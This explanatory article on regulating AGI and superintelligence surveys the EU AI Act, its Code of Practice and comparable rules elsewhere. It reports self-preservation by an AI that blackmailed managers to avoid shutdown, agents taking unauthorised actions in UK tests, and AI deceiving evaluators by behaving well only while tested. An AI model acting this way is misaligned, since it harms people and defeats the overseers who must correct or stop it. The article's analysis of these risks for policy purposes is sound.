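# Regulating artificial general intelligence and superintelligence: can today's regulatory models be extended?

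## What AGI and superintelligence are, and what existing AI rules assume

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that would match or exceed humans at most cognitive work. Superintelligence, also hypothetical, would far surpass the best human minds in nearly every field. OpenAI, Meta and other companies are openly trying to build one or both. Legislators and companies wrote today's AI rules mostly for software that has a known purpose, is controlled by a person, and makes mistakes that someone can correct afterwards. Whether those rules can be extended to AGI and superintelligence depends partly on what the two terms mean and partly on the assumptions behind the rules.

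### From narrow AI to superintelligence

Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a small set of tasks. A bank's credit-scoring program, for example, turns loan applications into scores and can do nothing else. The models behind ChatGPT and its rivals can each translate a letter, write a program or summarise a contract. The EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, calls such a system a general-purpose AI model, defined as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, according to the European Commission's *Article 3*. Such a model need not be AGI, because it can be competent at many tasks and still do most of them worse than a good professional would. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

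Common definitions of AGI are economic. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a report for the research institute RAND, set a lower bar, requiring only that systems match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. They think AGI in this sense could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier, with substantial uncertainty.

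The two definitions are similar but would classify some systems differently. A system meets RAND's definition if it matches people at desk work. OpenAI's requires the system to outperform people, to be highly autonomous and, on a plain reading, to be good at physical work too. A very capable system that waits for instructions at every step would not qualify under OpenAI's definition. Some researchers and executives already claim that early forms of AGI exist, and others dispute this partly because they use different definitions. A company whose legal duties depended on the term would have a strong incentive to favor the definition that suited it.

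In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of the term, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Researchers at Google DeepMind later put AGI and superintelligence on a single scale. On that scale, "competent" AGI outperforms half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "superhuman" AGI outperforms all skilled adults.

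Many writers expect recursive self-improvement to carry AI from the lower end of that scale to the top. An AI system designs a successor slightly better at AI research than itself, the successor does the same, and so on. In its full form, this process involves little or no human work. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a general reason to take it seriously: people can usually improve on a new technology, especially when the technology helps with the design. OpenAI has written that it believes AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within the next few years, though this is a developer's forecast about its own products. Nobody knows whether the loop would speed up or slow to a stop, because even a very clever researcher has to wait for chips to arrive and experiments to finish. But regulators have a problem well before the process reaches its full form, because a system they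 examined in March may have helped to build its replacement by June.

Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. This is close to the wording of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's definition with a narrower one from the International AI Safety Report, which requires systems to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A system that resisted its operators' control for an afternoon, until they cut the power, would meet the Code's definition but probably not the Report's.

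Barrett and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which the system undermines human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Some researchers worry that a system will suddenly escape from a laboratory, others that people will grow more dependent on AI over years until nobody can reverse it. The concept has nevertheless entered the law. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point to California's Senate Bill 53, a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the EU Code, all of which address it.

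### Three regulatory models

Risk-tier regulation sorts AI systems into classes and places heavier duties on the riskier ones. The EU AI Act is the main example. Duties usually depend on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If that purpose appears on a list of sensitive uses, such as credit scoring or the assessment of asylum claims, the system is generally high-risk. The duties fall on the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, and on the deployer, who uses it professionally. If either breaches them, national authorities can impose fines or have the system withdrawn. General-purpose models have separate rules, and under *Article 101* of the Act the European Commission can fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

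Human rights law starts from the person whom a system affects. An interference with a protected right, such as privacy or equal treatment, triggers the state's duty, whatever technology caused it. The state must protect people from private companies as well as from its own officials, and if it breaches this duty, the injured person can go to court for a remedy. States have begun to write this approach into an AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, drawn up by the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU). The Council of Europe (2026) recorded the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026 and counted 21 signatories a month later. The treaty enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. Its parties must also address risks from private actors, as the EU recalled in a declaration in the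 Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

Under company self-regulation, the developer writes its own rules. The usual instrument is a frontier safety framework, a published policy in which a developer names dangerous capabilities, says how it will test for them, and promises safeguards if a model has them. The duty to add safeguards is triggered when the company finds such a capability in its own tests, and the company alone bears that duty. If it breaks its promise, it loses reputation, staff and perhaps customers, but it faces no legal penalty unless a statute or contract has made the promise binding. The company can also change the promise. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rewrote the company's principles in 2026. OpenAI says that it must be prepared to update its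 positions as it learns more, and that it will be open about when, how and why its operating principles change.

In practice the models overlap. For instance, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU Code of Practice is a voluntary tool that helps developers comply with binding rules.

### A recruitment filter under all three

Suppose a firm receives 4,000 applications for 20 posts and buys a program to rank them. The program compares each CV with the job description and the firm's past hiring, and gives recruiters a score and a shortlist. Because the firm used to hire mostly men, the program has learned to mark down CVs with a gap for maternity leave.

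This is an easy case under the EU AI Act, because *Annex III* lists systems intended to analyse and filter job applications as high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives almost exactly this product as an example. It stays high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores are a primary input to their decision. *Employment Spotlight*, a note by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines, warns that human involvement alone does not change the classification.

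Before selling the filter, the vendor must document its purpose and show that it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer, as deployer, to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do the job, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that they are subject to the system. If a recruiter notices that the filter keeps ranking mothers at the bottom, and the employer has reason to think that the filter presents a risk, the employer must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authority without undue delay. The vendor then either retrains the program or loses its market. The duties in *Article 26* do not apply to such systems until 2 December 2027.

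Human rights law applies to the same facts but starts from the harm a person claims to have suffered. Suppose a rejected applicant learns that a program ranked her, suspects discrimination and sues. The state has met its obligations if its law forbids the discrimination, gives her access to the evidence, and lets a court order compensation. She doesn't need to show that the program belongs to any risk class, or even that it counts as AI.

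Self-regulation can also work here, if modestly. The vendor might promise to test every version for bias and hold back any that fails, and it might keep that promise because employers do not want a product that could get them sued. A frontier safety framework would not apply, because nobody fears that a CV filter will help build a weapon or escape its operators' control.

### The assumptions underneath

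All of this works because of five facts about the filter that nobody had to argue over. Each of them might not hold for a general, autonomous or superhuman system.

Risk tiers assume that a system's purpose is known in advance, and small changes of purpose can move a product from one tier to another. The European Commission treats a tool that ranks job applicants for an employer as high-risk, but it exempts a tool that schedules their interviews and places one that helps candidates improve their own CVs outside the category. A general-purpose model can do all three. The assumption has been under strain for some time. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes how the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023, when the Act was still a draft. The final text also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse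 and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Those additions help, but foreseeing the misuses of a system that can do most human work would require foreseeing almost everything people do.

A person or company was also always responsible for what the filter did. Providers and deployers are by definition people, companies or public bodies, and human rights law likewise requires a state that could have acted. An autonomous agent told to fill the 20 posts might decide by itself to search the applicants' social media, write to their former employers and hire another AI system to conduct interviews. A court could still hold the employer responsible, much as it holds employers responsible for staff, so autonomy alone need not stop the law from working. Loss of control is a harder problem, because a penalty works by getting someone to change what the system does, and nobody can change a system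 that is beyond human control.

The filter was easy to test. The vendor could run pairs of CVs that differed only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores, and a good result would still be valid days later. No comparable set of tests exists for a system that can attempt any task. Barrett and colleagues observe that traditional hazard analysis has worked best where engineers can trace failures to broken parts, in systems that behave mostly deterministically and do not learn or develop new capabilities. AI can violate those conditions, and it can cause a hazard while operating exactly as its developers trained it. The EU Code lists deception as a possible source of loss of control. A system capable of deception might recognise a test and behave well until it ended, and if the system were superhuman, evaluators might not understand its answers.

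The harm done by the filter could be repaired. The applicant can get compensation or a second look at her CV, and the employer can switch the program off. Remedies after the event suit harms that fall on particular people and leave the courts able to function. They are very poorly suited to permanent loss of control, which by the Report's definition has no clear way back. In the worst scenarios (human extinction, or the lasting disempowerment of humanity), there is no claimant and no court. How much weight this deserves depends on how likely one thinks such outcomes are, and someone who puts the chance near zero loses little by keeping the ordinary remedies.

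Finally, existing rules assume that lawmakers have time. Recruitment software in 2027 will do roughly the same job as when the drafters of the EU AI Act listed it, so a law that takes years can still fit. General-purpose AI has changed faster. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the Act's high-risk duties for recruitment start just over five years later. Part of that gap is due to political choice, and legislatures can move quickly when frightened. But if AI systems took over most AI research, several generations of models could be released and superseded within one round of amendments.

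The three regulatory models rely on these assumptions to different degrees. Human rights law can apply without a declared purpose, but it relies heavily on remedies after the harm. Self-regulation is the quickest to revise, but it depends almost entirely on companies testing their own products and being willing to act on bad results.

### Six positions and what divides them

There are six broad positions on how to regulate AGI and superintelligence. The first would extend risk tiers, tying more duties to a model's capabilities and fewer to its developer's stated purpose. The second would rely on human rights law, which already applies to any technology. The third would rely on developers' own frameworks, which can change as fast as the models do. The fourth would require approval before release and limit the pace of development. The fifth would prohibit superintelligence by statute and treaty.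 The sixth, held by sceptics, is that AGI needs no special regime because existing law can deal with actual harms as they arise.

People who agree about the danger can still disagree about how to regulate it, because they answer three practical questions differently. The first is whether the law can define AGI or superintelligence well enough for a court to tell which systems a rule covers. Without such a definition, a ban is hard to enforce and easy to evade. The second is whether anyone can test such a system before a company releases it or uses it internally. An approval regime does little good if the examiners cannot tell a safe system from a dangerous one. The third is whether states can enforce limits on each other when each suspects that its rival will cheat and gain from it.

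## Extending risk tiers: the EU AI Act and similar laws

A law can regulate dangerous systems without defining AI, let alone AGI. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argued that lawmakers should not use the term AI to set a law's scope, because it covers game-playing programs as well as driverless cars. Schuett proposed that they instead decide which risks to reduce and define the scope by the causes of those risks, which include how developers build a system, what people use it for, and what it can do. A law could combine these, for example by covering only facial recognition systems trained on labelled images and used by police.

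Schuett revised the paper after the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and in that version he asked whether this method would also work for AGI. Uses are little help there, because a general system has no particular use. He was wary of relying on technical approaches alone, since researchers disagreed about whether current ones could lead to AGI. That left capabilities, but he doubted that anyone could define general intelligence precisely enough for a court. He therefore suggested regulating narrower abilities that might lead to it, such as recursive self-improvement, "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". Read literally, that definition would cover a spam filter that learns from its mistakes, but a drafter could tighten it, and the method does not depend on this one example.

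Mahler (2022), in *Regulating Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, asked whether EU policymaking on AI was relevant to AGI. He observed that the 2021 AI Act proposal regulated only specific types of narrow AI. He thought lawmakers should prioritize those types because superintelligence scenarios were highly controversial and uncertain.

During negotiations on the Act, which entered into force in August 2024, legislators added rules for general-purpose models and made the heaviest duties depend on a model's capabilities, much as Schuett had recommended. The Code of Practice for such models then required its signatories to assess, among other risks, loss of control, the risk that worries people most about AGI. The EU has therefore already extended its risk tiers once, in a little over three years. Supporters of going further would need to add duties and close gaps, but the EU already has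 a regulator, a legal category for the most capable models and a system of fines.

The Act also applies to developers outside Europe who sell there. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, report an argument that the Code will become a worldwide baseline for its signatories, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and maintaining a separate model for Europe would be costly. They also report the counterargument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the full paperwork only to its European customers. This counterargument is weaker for frontier models, where reducing a risk may require changing the model.

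### What the Act requires, tier by tier

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits a short list of practices. These include using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and selling a system that exploits people's vulnerabilities in a way likely to cause significant harm. The list does not ban any system for being too capable or too hard to control.

The next tier, high-risk systems, includes products and safety components that EU safety law already covers, as well as the sensitive uses in the eight areas of Annex III (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life (Article 9) and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). The Commission can add new uses to Annex III without going back to the legislature, provided they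 are at least as risky as those already there.

The AI Act's general-purpose rules apply to the models that AI applications are built on. Article 53 requires providers of these models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, and have a copyright policy. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

Article 51 creates a category of models with systemic risk, roughly those with capabilities at the frontier. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, since compute is a rough proxy for capability. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the capability condition or of learning that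 it will. Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

Article 55 leaves most of the detail to the Code of Practice. A signatory first identifies the systemic risks its model might pose. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, based on what the model can do and how people are likely to use it. Then it tests the model, by asking it questions and in other ways. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the tests must also cover the model when it has tools and works as an agent inside a larger system. The Code lists adaptive learning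 and collusion with other AI systems among the sources of risk.

The company combines the test results with scenarios, estimates of harm, outside evaluations and reports from users, then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must use risk tiers linked to capabilities and leave a safety margin for whatever its tests may have missed. If the risk is unacceptable, it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. A developer of AGI who followed this process honestly would ask many of the right questions, but the process still depends heavily on the developer's own judgment of what is acceptable.

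Commentators disagree about the Code's legal force. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following it gives a provider a presumption of conformity with the Act, so a regulator would have to prove otherwise. Schwab and colleagues note that Article 55 lets providers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance but reserves the presumption for harmonised standards, which are formal technical standards that the EU publishes in its Official Journal. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. The Act's wording supports Schwab and colleagues' reading. A company that refuses to sign the Code must still meet the duties in Article 55, but it can propose its own way of doing so.

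### What the Omnibus delayed and what the Commission can enforce

In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act. It delayed the duties for high-risk systems in the Annex III areas from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). According to Schwab and colleagues, the Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity, so it can no longer turn the Code into a rule for companies that did not sign it.

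The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. Their providers have had duties since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties through its AI Office. Besides imposing the fines described earlier, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. Schwab and colleagues found eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, and only the EU's could act on its findings. The AI Office has also hired METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, to help it develop methods for assessing loss of control.

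By early October 2026 these powers were two months old, and no prominent case had yet shown how the Commission would use them. A contested investigation would normally take longer than that, so the lack of a case is weak evidence either way. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, thinks that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and that the repeated delays show the Act is faltering. The Omnibus did postpone the rules that depend on a system's use, but the rules that matter most for AGI went ahead on schedule.

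### A general agent sold through an API

Suppose a developer trains a model using more than 10^25 operations and builds an agent on it. The agent can browse the web, send emails, run code and work towards a goal for several days without help. The developer sells access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the developer's servers. The recruiting firm from the earlier example buys access and tells the agent to fill its 20 posts.

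Articles 53 and 55 fairly clearly apply to the model, because the developer placed it on the EU market by selling access there. The developer must have notified the Commission, tested the model for loss of control and the other systemic risks, and secured it against theft. These duties apply regardless of what the customer does with the model.

The agent is also an AI system, which carries its own set of duties, and the first uncertainty is who counts as the system's provider. If the developer sells the finished agent, it is the provider of both the model and the system. If it sells only the model, and the recruitment firm adds the tools and the software that keeps the model working towards its goal, the firm may be the system's provider. This also affects who supervises the agent, because the AI Office oversees some systems that run on general-purpose models and national authorities oversee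 others. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents complicate this division and could delay intervention.

The next step is to decide whether the agent is high-risk. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a developer that advertises the agent for hiring has a high-risk system. A developer that advertises it for general office work probably does too, if the Commission adopts its current draft guidelines. But if the developer clearly and consistently forbids recruitment in its terms, contracts and instructions, and the firm uses the agent for recruitment anyway, the firm has changed the system's purpose and becomes its provider under Article 25. The firm then has to manage the risks of an agent it did not build and cannot inspect.

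The Omnibus amended Article 25 to help a firm in this position. The original provider must supply technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. But these duties do not apply if the provider clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The exclusion that keeps the provider out of the high-risk tier may therefore also free it from having to help the customer. The exclusion will deter some customers, presumably as intended, but those who go ahead will know less about the risks than if the provider had to help them.

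From December 2027 the firm must also meet a deployer's duties, including human oversight. It is unclear how much oversight is enough when the agent sends hundreds of emails an hour. If the agent starts analysing applicants' facial expressions in video interviews without being told to, this may breach the rule on emotion recognition at work, even though neither company chose to do it. A court would probably look at who could have prevented it.

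If the agent causes serious harm, the provider of the high-risk system must report it within fixed deadlines under Article 73. The provider of the model must report it "without undue delay" under Article 55, which sets no specific deadline.

### The same agent used only inside the company

Suppose the developer then trains a better model and keeps it in-house. Hundreds of copies work as agents inside the company, writing code and running experiments for the next model. This is called internal deployment, and it is where recursive self-improvement would most plausibly begin.

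The duties on models start when a provider places a model on the market, and this developer has not done so. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that these duties do not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. One could argue that building next year's commercial model is essential to providing a product, or equally that it is research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. The developer's lawyers would say that an agent doing AI research fits this wording exactly. A regulator could answer that the exclusion covers models still under development, not finished models that a company has put to work. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle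 the point.

A company's duties for an internal agent may also depend on how it built the agent. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models treat further training of a model by the same provider as part of that model's life. If the agent is an improved version of a model already on sale, the duties under Article 55 arguably continue to apply, including for risks that stem from the model's development. If it comes from a new training run, those duties may not apply until release. A company could therefore have quite different obligations for two equally capable agents doing the same internal work.

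The rules for high-risk systems are clearer but less useful here. They cover a company that puts a system into service for its own use, so if the personnel department uses the agent to screen job applicants in the EU, the company has all the duties of both a provider and a deployer. But Annex III does not list AI research or software engineering, so the company could give the agent control over most of its research without the agent becoming high-risk. Other provisions exempt systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and most testing before release. If the work takes place entirely in California and nobody in the EU uses the agent's output, the Act may not apply.

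The Code provides some indirect protection. A company that has signed it and means to release a model eventually must assess the model's risks during development, so an internal agent with an expected release date should get at least some scrutiny. A company that never intends to release its model can avoid even that scrutiny. By contrast, California's Senate Bill 53 explicitly covers catastrophic risk from internal use.

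Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each described agents that took unauthorised action against real systems or people during capability tests. The Institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. An agent can evidently harm outsiders before anyone sells it. If an unreleased model in a European laboratory did so, the Act probably would not require its developer to tell the AI Office. The simplest fix would be to start the Article 55 duties when a company first makes internal use of a model above the threshold. That would require an amendment, and companies would object that it brings regulators into their research.

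### Intended purpose, and duties that do not fit agents

The most common complaint about applying risk tiers to general systems is that the tiers depend on a system's intended purpose. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, call this dependence the Act's foundational flaw. They argue that an agent works out its own steps, so the developer cannot foresee what it will do on the way to its goal. This goes too far, since employers are already responsible for their staff without being able to foresee every step they take. The Act's test is which uses are foreseeable, and a developer who sells an agent that can read documents and rank people can foresee its use in recruitment.

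A better objection is that the provider controls the description, so it might avoid the high-risk tier just by describing its product narrowly. Gardhouse and colleagues write that it was unsettled until recently whether this would work. The Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 resolve much of the uncertainty. They treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including contracts and instructions. If that material shows that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, a disclaimer in the terms of service will not keep the system out of the high-risk tier.

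This reverses the default, which would matter a great deal for AGI. A system that can do most cognitive work can do the work in all eight areas of Annex III. Its provider would have to accept the high-risk duties or bar its use in schools, courts, workplaces and the other listed areas, which would exclude much of its market. But the guidelines are a draft, would not bind courts, and leave the Annex III list unchanged. An agent that breaks into computers or resists shutdown is not high-risk for that reason. The high-risk tier is therefore likely to cover AGI for its everyday uses but miss the behavior that makes it different from other software, leaving that behavior to the rules on models.

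The duties may also be the wrong ones. Article 15 relies on accuracy, consistency and robustness, which work well for a credit-scoring program because its outputs can be checked against known results. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates limited housing assistance and must balance efficiency, fairness and local policy. No single answer is correct, so accuracy can't be measured. They also describe an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad goal and access to the emails of a simulated company. Claude learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Claude had understood its task, so its provider would have learned nothing about the blackmail from an accuracy score, though a good robustness test might have exposed it.

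### The split between model and system

The EU AI Act divides responsibility between the maker of a model and whoever builds a system on it. Osmond and Jego argue that this division doesn't work for agents. They imagine a company that takes a freely downloadable model, puts it in a loop that lets it act repeatedly, and connects it to a live database. A small, old model in such a loop can act with a good deal of autonomy, while a frontier model that only answers questions cannot. Rules that focus on the most advanced models won't cover the small one.

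They add that the Act provides no clear way to assign responsibility for the combination. This is only partly true. If the company changes the system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, Article 25 makes the company the provider. If the system stays outside the high-risk areas, few duties apply to anyone, because the model is too small for Article 55 and the system is in the lowest tier.

For frontier models, the problem is more that developers and customers each lack information. A developer cannot anticipate every risk from combining its model with a customer's tools, and the customer depends on the developer to explain how the model behaves. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that risk management has to continue after deployment. They also think some safeguards, such as preventing the model from producing prohibited content, should be applied at the model level, because making every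 customer build them separately would be wasteful and less reliable.

AGI could make the split harder to maintain. A company might build AGI by combining several unremarkable models with memory and tools. The Act attaches systemic risk to a model, so regulators would have to decide which component had the dangerous capability. The Code's requirement to test models inside larger systems helps if one frontier model provides most of the capability, but much less if it comes from many ordinary models.

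### The disputed meaning of systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Lawyers disagree about nearly every part of this definition, especially the word "specific".

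Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, consider three readings of the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Under the strictest, a type of risk counts only if weaker models do not pose it at all. Almost nothing would qualify, because older models can already help with cyberattacks and disinformation. The loosest reading includes any risk from abilities that advanced models have, even if weaker models share those abilities, so it would cover discrimination and false statements produced on a large scale. They think a middle reading prevails, although they would prefer a more open definition. Under this reading, a risk counts if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models. Bioweapons would count, for instance, if frontier models helped an attacker much more than their predecessors did.

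Loss of control fits this reading well today but could fit it less well over time. If many companies had models that could escape human control, the tenth-best model might be about as dangerous as the best. The risk would then no longer be specific to the frontier, even though it was greater than ever. Hacker and colleagues describe a related "moving target problem", in which a model can lose its systemic-risk status because a rival releases a better one, although its own risks have not changed. The compute presumption reduces this problem because the compute used to train a model never falls, but a provider can try to rebut the presumption.

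The same authors object that the definition requires an effect on the EU market, an odd way to describe harm to democracy or human dignity. They would read "market" broadly, as a legal space that includes fundamental rights. They also criticize the Code for leaving discrimination and other rights violations off its list of four compulsory risks. Someone mainly worried about superintelligence might welcome that list because it focuses on catastrophic risks. The list reflects a political choice that a later Code could reverse.

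Hacker and colleagues suggest that the Act should define systemic risk without mentioning the most advanced models, and then state separately which models have duties under Article 55. That would also suit AGI better, because legislators could keep a duty in place for every model above a fixed level of capability, even if such models became common.

### Calculating a risk nobody has measured

A system of risk tiers needs a way to measure risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) found no official method for calculating it in the Commission's original impact assessment or its later guidelines. The word "combination" is also open to interpretation, and different ways of combining probability and severity can give different results.

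Companies do many of these calculations themselves. Under Article 6, a provider can decide that a system covered by Annex III poses no significant risk, which takes it out of the high-risk tier. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company chooses the method, or adjusts what it measures, to get a lower classification. They think the Act implies a severity-first approach.

Considering severity first would make a large difference for loss of control. There are no past cases from which to estimate how often a superhuman system would permanently escape control, and informed people's estimates range from negligible to very likely. A company that multiplies probability by severity can therefore reach almost any answer by choosing its probability. If severity comes first, the possibility of an irreversible catastrophe is enough to trigger strict duties, and disagreement about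 probability affects only how much the company has to do. The drawback is that such a rule could impose heavy duties because of a speculative scenario. The Code's capability tiers and safety margin are a compromise between these approaches, but each company applies them itself.

### ESM3 and the limits of "general-purpose"

The rules on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a protein model that falls outside the rules for this reason. Scientists give ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it fills in the rest, so they can use it to design proteins that do not exist in nature. Its smallest version is free to download for research.

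Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They acknowledge that this judgment is qualitative, and other researchers doubt that current biological tools add much to the real danger. But the legal problem remains even if ESM3 is harmless, because a more dangerous successor would fall into the same gap.

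The Act requires "significant generality" but does not specify whether generality within biology is enough. The Commission's guidelines suggest it is not. Their indicative criterion for a general-purpose model is training compute above 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 does not use human language. The guidelines also list models of physical systems as examples of models that are not general-purpose.

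The smallest version appears to fail the compute test, although Qureshi and colleagues say that even this version passes, with about 10^24 operations. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each unit of training data), a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion units of data needs about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, well under the threshold. By the same rule, the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, exceeds it. The free version, which worries Qureshi and colleagues most, therefore probably fails both tests.

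The Commission could close the gap by reading "generality" more broadly and then designating ESM3 as a model with systemic risk. The Act mentions biological sequences among the factors for designation, which suggests that legislators had such models in mind. Qureshi and colleagues favor designating ESM3 this way and revising the guidelines as the easiest immediate remedy. A more lasting solution would be to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any dangerous model, general or not.

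AGI would easily pass the generality test, but this gap could exempt superhuman systems that are narrow. A model far better than any person at designing viruses or breaking into computers could be extremely dangerous and still fail the test because it can do little else. Extending the rules only to more general systems would leave it out.

### Twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China

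A survey by Schwab and colleagues helps show whether governments are extending risk tiers to the dangers of AGI. It covers twenty "middle powers", jurisdictions that matter in AI but host no frontier developer, including the EU, the UK, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the original legal texts, found 101 relevant instruments, and coded every provision on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where rules were absent, and experts on each jurisdiction checked the results.

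Sixteen of the twenty had rules on at least three of the four matters, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Eleven provisions on risk assessment covered loss of control, though one instrument can contain several provisions. Five of the eleven apply before a model's release, all in EU instruments, including the voluntary Code. Another four make a public authority responsible for the assessment.

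Some prohibitions also address loss of control, mostly in the United Arab Emirates, whose ethics principles are advisory. The Australian state of New South Wales expects its agencies to consider a working kill switch and limits on self-replication. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions. No two of these measures share a threshold or trigger.

Outside the EU, South Korea has gone furthest. Its Framework Act sets a compute threshold and places binding duties on companies that develop or deploy AI, but it names no catastrophic risk. The survey is inconsistent about whether the Act legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Its abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a requirement, but its detailed findings count Article 30 of the Act as one.

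Schwab and colleagues admit that their survey is biased towards the EU, because they built its categories partly from EU law. They also left out defence and national security, where states might have unpublished rules. Neither limitation explains why so few countries have put binding duties on developers. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have all drafted bills that would impose such duties, but none has passed. Chile's government modelled its bill closely on the EU AI Act. Academics, businesses and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings, according to one local expert, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

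## Relying on human rights law

Under the EU AI Act, lawyers can dispute whether an agent is high-risk or whether a developer has put its model on the market. A human rights claim instead depends on whether someone's rights were at stake and what the state did to protect them. A model that never leaves the laboratory can endanger lives as much as one on sale, so a government's duty to protect life could in principle cover both. Supporters of this approach conclude that states can start regulating AGI without first agreeing on what it is. Some also argue that international law already requires them to.

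### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, completed in 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. It creates duties for the states that join it and for the EU, but not for companies. A party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to private firms acting for them. For other private firms, Article 3 lets the party either apply the treaty's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures", and the party must declare which it will do.

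According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway chose direct application and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act. Within the EU, the treaty may therefore do little to close the Act's gaps for a laboratory that keeps its model in-house.

The duties cover a system's whole life, from design to retirement. Each party must adopt or keep measures that protect dignity, equality and privacy, make AI systems transparent enough to oversee, and hold someone responsible for the harm these systems cause. People whose rights a system significantly affects must get enough information to contest its decisions. Article 16 requires parties to ensure that AI risks are identified, assessed and reduced repeatedly as systems change, with testing before first use where appropriate. Each party must also consider whether some uses of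 AI need a moratorium or a ban. A government could cite this provision in support of banning certain uses of AGI, but it would also comply if it considered a ban and rejected it.

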